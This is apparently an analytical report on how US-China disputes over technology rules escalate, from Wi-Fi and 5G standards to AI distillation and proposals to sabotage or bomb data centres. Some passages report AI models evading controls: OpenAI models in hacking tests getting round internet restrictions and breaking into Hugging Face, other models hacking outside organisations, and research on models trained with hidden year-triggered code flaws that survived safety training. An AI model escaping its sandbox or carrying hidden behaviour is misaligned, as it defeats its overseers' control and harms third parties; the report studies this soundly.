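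Once both states have adopted A, China may still prefer that both use B, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore holds without inspectors, whereas under the Baruch Plan a state could have gained by cheating. *The Economics of Networks* applies the same game to competing firms and adds that they may not settle on the standard with the highest joint profit.

The difficulty is reaching an agreement in the first place. If neither side knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses its own standard with probability 0.6. (China then expects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from adopting A and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from adopting B, so it has no reason to prefer either.) The two sides choose the same standard only 48% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's standard.

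The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that most disputes over international communications are like this. Both agreements in the table lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, and states argue over which point on it to choose. States agreed with little conflict when they had no strong preference, as with the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s, but when they did, the dispute was more intense and bargaining power decided it. Krasner found that a shift in power, usually caused by a new technology, set off these controversies.

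A state's bargaining power depends partly on what it can get without an agreement. Suppose the United States and China both have home markets so large that each would get 2.2 by keeping its own standard while the other kept a different one. Each then does best to keep its own whatever the other does, so the standards split. Taking turns over several standards would give each an average of 2.5, but neither has much reason to fight over the difference. If only the United States has such a market, it keeps its own standard, A, and China adapts.

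This game assumes that accepting the other side's standard is better than having no agreement. A government that thinks the other side's technology would expose it to spying might value accepting that standard at −1, and would then prefer no agreement.

### WAPI

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to support its own security standard, WAPI, which protects traffic between a computer and a wireless access point. Engineers elsewhere were finishing a different standard, 802.11i. China gave the WAPI encryption algorithm only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, as Eastwood told an American standards conference in 2004. Ellinger (2006) said in a presentation at Stanford that there were 11 Chinese companies a foreign firm could partner with.

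A foreign firm would therefore have had to work with a likely competitor. At the same conference, Rollins (2004), from an American industry association, quoted a complaint that this would force firms to hand over technology, apparently in breach of China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and that the standard would isolate Chinese products from the larger world market. The chipmakers Intel and Broadcom said they would not make WAPI equipment, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004). Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April. On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay, less than six weeks before the rule was due to take effect.

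China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to make WAPI a world standard. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* reports that the members chose 802.11i instead in a ballot that ended on 8 March 2006. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reports that eight of 25 members supported WAPI. WAPI's Chinese backers accused the American developers of the rival standard of "dirty tricks", and China said it would persist with WAPI at home.

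The dispute never went beyond protest, the first step of the ladder. China gave way in 2004 largely because it had little to gain from acting alone. Most laptops sold there used foreign chips, so a rule that Intel refused to follow would have hurt Chinese buyers and computer makers first. This fits Krasner's view that power settles such disputes.

The two governments could also take their complaints to the WTO. At the April meeting they failed to settle another dispute, over a 17% tax on chips that China mostly refunded to domestic producers, leaving them paying 3%. The United States had already taken that case to the WTO, as CIO (2004) reported, and the two sides settled in July. The WTO is now much less able to resolve such disputes. Since December 2019 its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

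From about 2009, China approved phones with ordinary Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple and other manufacturers worked around the split by selling phones that supported both.

### The Dubai conference

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on connecting national telephone networks. The internet had since developed largely outside treaties. Engineers agreed its protocols in open meetings, and an American non-profit organisation, ICANN, managed its names and addresses under a contract with the US government. Many countries thought this arrangement gave the US too much control. Before a UN summit in 2003, China had proposed an internet treaty and a new international organisation to go with it.

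Fidler (2013), in *Internet Governance and International Law*, explains what divided the conference. Russia proposed that governments have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. The final treaty left this out, and the head of the ITU stressed that the text never mentioned the internet. The United States still objected to new articles on network security and unsolicited mass messages, which it thought governments could use to justify censorship. It also disliked a non-binding resolution saying that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance. The internet scholar Milton Mueller, who also opposed government control, called such fears "ITU-phobia". Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed the treaty, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan and the members of the EU.

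FierceWireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* reports that The Economist described the split as a "digital cold war", but the article itself predicted little short-term effect. The article's prediction was more accurate. Countries that refused the new treaty were still bound by the old one, and those that signed didn't need it to control the internet at home. Networks kept connecting because the engineers' protocols had not changed. Failing to agree did almost no harm to either camp, so neither had a reason to go beyond protest.

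Washington also gave up part of what others had complained about when it ended its contract with ICANN in 2016. Relations with China over hacking worsened after Dubai, and in May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing commercial secrets. Those charges belong on the third step, but the quarrel was about espionage and would have happened whatever the delegates had signed. China was also filtering foreign websites long before 2012.

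Governments still disagree about the treaty. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that before an ITU conference in Doha in November 2026, some governments wanted to reopen negotiations and others wanted to stop reviewing the treaty altogether. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how the conference had settled this, but 158 of the 179 states attending signed the final documents. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that members also re-elected the agency's American head, with 164 of 173 votes and no challenger. Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) notes that the UN General Assembly had already reaffirmed the model in which companies, engineers and civil groups share in running the internet.

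### The UN talks on cyberattacks

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998. From 2004, groups of government experts met behind closed doors to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The groups had members from 15 countries at first and later from 25, and they could report only by consensus. In their 2015 report, the experts asked states not to attack each other's cyber emergency response teams, or each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

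The talks broke down in June 2017. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed additions to the list of agreed legal principles: a state's right to respond to unlawful acts, its right to self-defence, and the law that limits conduct in war. Cuba openly rejected the text, and Russia and China reportedly did too. The Cuban delegate said the text would legitimise cyber war, and Western lawyers replied that these rules already applied.

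Both sides could say they were trying to prevent war. A rule that allows self-defence may deter an attacker, but it may also give a government an excuse to use force after a cyberattack. *Back to Square One?*, a commentary from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, reports that the Russian envoy Andrei Krutskikh argued that states first needed a reliable way to identify attackers. This is a reasonable worry, since a state that names the wrong culprit could strike an innocent one. But the commentary also notes that he had wanted cyberattacks treated as armed attacks, which would let states defend themselves. *The Year in Review* (2017), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives two accounts of the collapse. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text before Cuba refused at the last minute, and in the other, the great powers' views of cyberspace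 were too far apart for any deal.

On 27 June 2017, days after the final session of the talks, the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine and disabled companies around the world. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. The attackers had put a back door into Ukrainian accounting software by April, when the talks were still under way, although a dataset would show a rule dispute followed by an attack.

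In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two groups to do much the same work. The United States sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an open-ended one that any UN member could join. *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025) reports that the Americans and their partners worried that state sovereignty would dominate the open group and that the group would undo what the experts had agreed. Russia said that a small group would produce "club agreements" serving a few Western countries. The Philippines and others urged them to work together.

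This resembled the outcome of the game in which each side keeps its own standard, but it didn't last. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. A second open-ended group continued its work through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in May 2024 it launched a directory of contacts that governments can use to reach one another about cyber incidents. In July 2025 it agreed to replace the separate tracks with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the move to a permanent process as arguably no less significant than the group's work on the rules. The body's long official title combines a French suggestion with a Russian one, according to the Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank.

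The negotiators weakened the text to reach agreement. They dropped earlier language reaffirming that international law applies to cyberspace, to balance the removal of a reference to a possible new treaty. They also left out a checklist for putting the agreed norms into practice, and a proposed group on international law, which some states feared would lead to a new treaty.

This dispute over rules never went beyond protest. The consensus rule helped because neither camp could use its own forum to outvote the other, so each could take part in both. Many smaller states also wanted to avoid the cost of attending two sets of meetings. But the consensus rule also produces texts that do little to restrain anyone, and Marconi and Greco note that no mechanism exists to hold states to account for cyber operations that damage international security.

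States now disagree over procedure too. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that at the mechanism's first meeting, in March 2026, Russia, China and Iran wanted all members to approve the leaders of two working groups, while the EU, Japan, Egypt and others were content to let the chair choose them. The chair chose Australia and Egypt for one group and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the other. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) reports that some states objected in July, but the session went ahead. The working groups are due to meet from 7 December.

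### Huawei and 5G

The dispute over Huawei escalated further than these, even though everyone had agreed on the standard. Engineers from Huawei, the American company Qualcomm and many others wrote the specifications for 5G mobile networks in a single international partnership, 3GPP. In 2016 they compromised on how to correct transmission errors, choosing the method Huawei favoured for control signals and the one Qualcomm favoured for data.

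The dispute was over who should build the networks, and Britain at first treated it as an engineering question. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw, examined the company's equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese interference.

But inspection couldn't settle what worried Australia and the United States, which was how Huawei would respond to an order from Beijing. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a supplier can change a network's software with an update after an inspector has examined it. In August 2018 Australia shut out suppliers likely to be subject to such orders from a foreign government. Huawei offered in 2019 to sign "no-spy" agreements, but this ran into the commitment problem,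 since no foreign court could enforce the promise against Beijing. Repairing every flaw the British found would not have removed the objection. In terms of the game, Australia and the United States now preferred going without Huawei's equipment to accepting it.

The United States and China then both put pressure on other countries. American officials warned allies that the United States might share less intelligence with those that used Huawei equipment. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador to Germany said that excluding the company would have consequences, and mentioned the German cars sold in China. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment containing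 replacement chips, so in July the government reversed its decision and ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. The next year the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson won about 2% of a large contract with state-owned China Mobile, down from about 11% in the previous round.

This dispute reached the third step, coercion of firms. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and Ericsson's loss looks like a mild Chinese counterpart, although Beijing never called it that. Canada's arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, concerned American sanctions on Iran, not 5G. No government threatened force. Countries that excluded Huawei could buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, and Huawei could survive on its home market, so neither side was as desperate as Japan had been for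 oil. Donald Trump also said in 2019 that Huawei might be part of a trade deal, which made the security objection look negotiable and probably encouraged Beijing to bargain.

The common standard survived as well. After the blacklisting, some American engineers held back from standards meetings because they feared that sharing technical information with Huawei would break the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that they could take part, since their absence would have left more of the decisions to Huawei.

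### Where governments contest AI standards

The main international forum for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, chaired by a Huawei employee. China now says it leads the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 on general subjects such as data governance and 49 for particular industries (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). They include a guideline on the risks of generative AI that China is drafting with several other countries.

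Chinese officials describe this as a move from taking part to leading. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, quotes an official as saying that EU bodies have adopted one Chinese-led standard, on data quality, as a technical reference for checking whether AI systems comply with the rules. Leading a project gives a country influence over the draft, but other members still vote on it, as China found with WAPI. The count of 78 also gives little indication of how many will matter. If the official is right, the EU's adoption is the game's ordinary result, in which one side accepts the other's version because a shared standard is useful.

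ITU members agreed in Doha to prioritize AI standards for security and interoperability. This could revive the argument from Dubai about whether a UN agency or private technical bodies should be in charge. American companies would probably prefer the private bodies, where their engineers have more say than governments do. If the ITU produced standards that companies ignored, the result would resemble the 2012 Dubai treaty, which annoyed many governments and changed little.

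Standards for AI agents have more in common with WAPI. American developers published the most widely used protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, and have handed them to an open-source foundation. China issued its own national standards in June. As in 2003, the standards cover security and identity, and a country with a large market is backing its own specification. But translating between two agent protocols in software is much cheaper than putting a new chip in every laptop, so a split would cost less. China would also have less reason to back down, because its firms now depend less on foreign suppliers for their models. The parallel would be closest if Beijing required foreign agents to use a Chinese identity system whose details it shared only with Chinese firms.

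Distrust of AI models most closely resembles the Huawei case. A standard can specify how to test a model, but a model that passes may still behave differently in situations the testers didn't try. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to insert flaws into computer code when the prompt gave a particular year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A certificate can't reassure a government that suspects a rival of doing this, even if the government helped to run the body that issued it. The American order against DeepSeek's products in civilian agencies already treats the supplier's nationality as part of the problem. Third countries could face the same pressure Britain faced if Washington or Beijing made the choice of model a condition of sharing intelligence or selling chips.

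AI is easier to manage than 5G in one respect, because a country can download a model with published weights, run it on its own computers without a connection to the developer, and refuse later updates. The model could still have hidden behaviour, but the supplier can't change the model or switch it off. Countries can't run the strongest American models this way, because customers can use them only through services that the companies control.

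## Acts that are lawful under one side's rules and hostile under the other's

The split over Wi-Fi standards did little harm, partly because each government applied its own rule on its own territory. Conflicting rules are more dangerous when both apply in the same place. Sailors, police or engineers can then follow their own country's law while, in the other side's view, breaking the law, and a confrontation can start without either government choosing it.

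### Spying off the Chinese coast

A coastal state's exclusive economic zone reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state controls the fish, oil and other resources there, while foreign ships and aircraft remain free to travel through. The convention has no explicit rule on whether a foreign navy may gather intelligence in the zone. The United States thinks navies may do so, as on the high seas, but China thinks they need its permission to do so in its zone.

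Pedrozo (2009) argues in *Close Encounters at Sea* that the convention left navies' existing rights in these zones unchanged. *Not an Impeccable Argument* (Valencia, 2009) considers the American legal case flawed because it relies so heavily on interpreting the convention, which the United States has never ratified. The United States says the relevant parts bind all states as customary law. Custom develops from what states do and what other states tolerate. If American ships stayed away, or China stopped objecting to them, the other side's interpretation would grow stronger, so the legal dispute itself gives both navies a reason to send ships.

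On 23 March 2001 a Chinese frigate confronted the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed American survey ship, in the Yellow Sea and ordered it out of China's exclusive economic zone. The Bowditch left, the American embassy protested, and the ship returned with an armed escort, as Pedrozo recounts. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane it was tracking off the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet* (Kirgis, 2001), a legal note written the next day, places the collision at least 50 miles from the island, well outside China's territorial airspace but inside the zone.

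The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield, apparently without verbal permission. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an American official recalls that the State Department didn't know the crew's condition at first, and that the story was leading CNN's news by midnight in Washington. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments disagreed about what caused the collision, whether Washington would apologise and whether China could inspect the plane (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

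An ambiguous letter ended the standoff. The American ambassador wrote that his country was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. China could present this as an apology, while the United States could point out that it had not admitted fault for the collision or the flight. Neither side had to give up its version of the rule, and American surveillance flights resumed.

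On 8 March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed surveillance ship, about 75 nautical miles from Hainan. They were a naval intelligence ship, two patrol vessels from civilian agencies and two small trawlers, according to RSIS (2009), a Singapore research institute. *The Legality of Foreign Military Activities in the Exclusive Economic Zone* reports that two of the five came within eight metres of the Impeccable. The Impeccable withdrew and returned the next day with a destroyer.

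The two governments barely argued about the facts. AMTI, a maritime research programme at CSIS, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused the ship of breaking international and Chinese law by working in the zone without permission. China's defence ministry called the harassment "normal activities of law enforcement". American officials called the ship's work "routine operations in international waters".

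Warships ordering vessels away and escorting them back are displays of force, so this dispute over rules reached the fourth step of the ladder, unlike the disputes over chips and standards. The two militaries have since agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, but not on who has the right to be there.

Rivalry with the United States gave China a reason to press its legal objection. The Impeccable was near the Sanya naval base, and *Overview of the US-China impeccable incident* finds it most likely that Chinese leaders thought it was collecting underwater sounds that would help track their submarines. India also objects to foreign military exercises in its exclusive economic zone without its consent. In April 2021 an American destroyer sailed through that zone to challenge the Indian rule, and the US Navy publicly announced it. India responded only by raising its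 concerns through diplomatic channels. The comparison isn't exact, because a single passage is less threatening than a search for submarines, but the same legal disagreement has produced no collisions between India and the United States.

### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

A state can also apply its rules abroad by asking another country's police to enforce them. On 1 December 2018 Canadian officers arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, as she changed planes in Vancouver. American prosecutors wanted her extradited for fraud. They said she had misled HSBC in 2013 about Huawei's control of a company doing business in Iran, and so exposed the bank to penalties under American sanctions.

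China didn't accept that an American court had jurisdiction over a Chinese executive's meeting with a bank in Hong Kong. Canada treated the US request to extradite the executive as an ordinary one under their treaty. Canada extradites people only for acts that would also be crimes there, and its own sanctions on Iran no longer covered the executive's conduct. But in May 2020 a Canadian judge let the case continue, because lying to a bank can be fraud in Canada whatever the reason for the lie. Donald Trump had already made the request look less ordinary by saying he would intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal.

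Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat working for a conflict-research organisation, and Michael Spavor, who arranged trips to North Korea. It accused them of endangering national security and denied any link to her case. In January 2019 a Chinese court increased another Canadian's sentence for drug smuggling from 15 years in prison to death, and in March China blocked canola seed from a large Canadian exporter. Kovrig and Spavor were held in cells during Meng's case, while she lived in her own house in Vancouver with an ankle monitor.

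On 24 September 2021 Meng flew home after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors. She accepted that she had misled the bank but did not plead guilty. China released the two Canadians the same day, after holding them for 1,019 days. Whatever the official charges, the timing strongly suggests that China held them to get her back.

Canada and China had no serious quarrel before the arrest and had recently been exploring a free trade agreement. The dispute took them to the third step within days and kept them there for almost three years. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that a rule dispute can be an independent cause of escalation. But the rule belonged to the United States, China's main rival, which was also trying to keep Huawei out of its allies' mobile networks, so the arrest drew Canada into an existing rivalry.

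American sanctions law has angered friendly countries too. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. President François Hollande complained to Barack Obama, but France did not detain any Americans in response. It also had less reason to do so, because no senior French banker was in jail abroad.

The American rule on remote access to chips applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so many more foreigners could now break American law without leaving home. If a third country arrested a Chinese data-centre executive at Washington's request, Beijing could model its response on the Meng case.

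### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies in many countries do this, but AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

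On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests with false accounts and resellers that hid where the traffic came from. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, but didn't accuse the government of directing them.

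China replied the next day. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it, according to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

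The Chinese charge of a double standard is partly fair. Elon Musk has acknowledged in court that his company xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American company can learn from them without creating fake customer accounts.

American law gives Washington less support than the word "theft" suggests. Sokhansanj goes through the possible claims:

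- Copyright doesn't help, because an AI system can't be an author and its output has protection only where a human contributed enough.
- A trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from a model.
- Distillation often breaks the provider's terms of service, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 that alone has generally not been enough to count as computer crime.
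- Getting back in with false accounts after the provider has cut off access may well violate the anti-hacking statute.

Other lawyers also treat the question as open. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee (2026) thinks the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access and on the contracts and statutes that limit that access. In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan calls distillation "largely uncharted by U.S. law".

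The American case is strongest on the use of false accounts and weakest on distillation itself, while the Chinese reply is mostly about distillation. That leaves some room for a narrow understanding about false accounts. Such an understanding would be awkward for the companies involved, but Beijing could accept it without conceding that distillation is wrong.

In testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood calls the methods Chinese companies use to copy American AI "inherently escalatory". The governments' responses have been milder than that implies. A bill in Congress would provide for sanctions, but Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities had told users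 to uninstall Anthropic's models over alleged security flaws. That instruction is similarly mild and belongs on the third step, like the American order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies.

Distillation also doesn't involve the physical encounters that made the South China Sea dangerous, because an American company can block a suspicious customer remotely. Blocking works at least sometimes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

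A riskier recommendation in the agencies' September advisory is that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. An American lawyer could defend this as protecting a service from people who have broken its terms. If a Chinese hospital or electricity company later relied on a model trained on deliberately bad answers, Beijing could reasonably call the altered answers sabotage.

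### Accidents that look like attacks

An AI system can also do something hostile that nobody intended, whereas the acts in the distillation dispute were deliberate. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls this an "inadvertent and autonomous hack". Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations.

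Writers published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have warned about what could happen if such an accident in China or the United States affected the other country. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that governments may not be able to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that AI systems leave them less time to find out. In the center's collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Dong Ting argues that faked videos pose a related risk. When trust is low, people assume the worst about anything still unclear, and a government may protest before anyone has established the facts.

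Officials who reason correctly from the same evidence can reach different conclusions about an incident, depending on how suspicious they already were. Suppose an AI agent on a foreign server breaks into the control system of a Chinese port, and the evidence is three times as likely if the break-in was deliberate as if it was an accident. If the server is in Canada, Chinese officials might start with a 5% suspicion that such an event would be deliberate, or odds of 1 to 19. The evidence raises the odds to 3 to 19, about 14%. If the server is in the United States and they start at 50%, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. They would treat the first break-in as a probable accident and the second as a probable attack.

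A denial from Washington wouldn't change the estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. Detailed logs from the company might change it. If convincing logs were six times as likely to be available after an accident as after a deliberate act, the 75% would fall to 33%. But the logs would also reveal some of what the model can do, which the company or its government may not want a rival to know. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, which at least gives them a way to share such information.

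The rules on state responsibility may add to the suspicion. A state is generally not responsible for what a private company does unless the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Washington could therefore truthfully say that a runaway model was the company's responsibility. But MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing system in which American authorities use export controls to decide who may use the strongest American models. A Chinese official could easily conclude that a government with that much say over a model must have known what the model was doing. The American agencies made a similar inference when they said that Beijing was probably aware of Chinese companies' distillation.

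The Hugging Face break-in caused no international crisis, and governments have tolerated a great deal of deliberate hacking without using force. In 2014, for example, the United States responded to Chinese hackers with criminal charges. An AI accident in an ordinary office network would probably lead to a protest or sanctions. An accident that disabled military communications during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much more dangerous, because commanders might expect such an attack just before a war and would have little time to check whether it was deliberate.

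### The quarrel between Europe and the United States

The European Union and the United States also disagree sharply over the EU's rules for technology companies. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to deal with illegal content and submit to scrutiny, and the Digital Markets Act limits how the biggest technology companies can use their power over other businesses. Most of the companies these laws affect are American.

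In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. American trade officials responded by naming European companies that could face restrictions, including the French AI developer Mistral. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

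The dispute reached AI models in 2026. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. A separate concern arose in Britain in September. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to the government's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and that some in the government feared companies were falling into line with American protectionism.

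The visa bans put this quarrel on the third step, as high as the Meng affair, though losing a visa is much less serious than spending almost three years in prison. A dispute over rules evidently doesn't need a hostile relationship to get that far. But this one has carried no military danger. Allies came close to a militarized dispute in early 2026, and they were arguing about territory. In January Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, and the White House at first would not rule out force. Several European countries sent small numbers of troops to the island. Trump threatened eight countries with tariffs, then dropped the threat on 21 January and said he would not use force. The European Parliament froze its work on a trade deal because of the Greenland dispute, which it hadn't done over the visa bans.

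Prior rivalry seems to matter mostly because it changes what each side thinks it will lose. EU officials do not expect X's handling of illegal posts to affect Europe's ability to defend itself. But the American advisory on distillation warned that the practice would strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. Once a government believes that, it treats a breach of a company's terms of service as a security problem and involves its intelligence agencies.

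The European comparison can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of subject matter, because platform rules have much less to do with weapons than AI models do. Europe also relies on American forces for its defence, so its restraint may partly reflect weakness as well as friendship. A better test would be a French or South Korean company distilling American models on the same scale as Chinese companies have. Washington would probably be angry, but the National Security Agency would be very unlikely to write the complaint.

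## Enforcing limits on AI by sabotage or force

A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI could go beyond restricting what the rival buys and attack its data centres. That would be the most direct route from a dispute over rules to war, because one state would be using force to impose a limit that the other had rejected. No government appears to have publicly threatened to do this, but researchers have proposed both a system in which rival powers deter each other by threatening sabotage and a treaty that authorises force against violators.

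### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to become the only one with superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They think this deterrence will arise whether or not anyone plans it, and that governments should try to make it stable.

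The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Under it, a state attacks first to stop a project it fears. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They think this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Rivals would have reason for alarm because the leading state might gain weapons that nobody could resist, or might lose control of its AI. Ordinary AI services and AI that only helps human researchers would not be targets.

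Governments would start with mild responses so that the other side had a chance to stop.

| Response | Example | Place on the five-step ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Recruiting a developer's employees | Below the ladder, since rivals spy on each other constantly |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupting a training run | Third step, if anyone discovers it |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power or cooling | Third or fourth step, depending on whether armed forces do it |
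| Physical attack | Missile strikes on data centres | Fourth step |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Fifth step |

To keep the system stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. This conflicts with the advice of Frelinger and Mueller, who want American AI to be resilient enough to survive an attack.

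*Superintelligence Strategy* has a point here, because a state that can't disable a project quietly may turn to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if it rested on missile threats alone. But an industry that is easy to sabotage is also exposed to attackers with other motives. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to financial and consumer services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran attacked as part of a wider war, not to enforce a limit on AI.

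### A treaty that authorises force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants to stop its development altogether. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that countries in an agreement to stop it should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit some 2025 models already exceeded. It would also restrict research that made AI more capable and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. By comparison, the American remote-access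 rule of November 2026 applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

Article XII of the draft authorises "protective actions". A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, or seize or bomb the chips. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

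These powers also apply to countries that never joined. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states may still attack it if it later starts building superintelligence. So a state could face military force for breaking a rule it had rejected.

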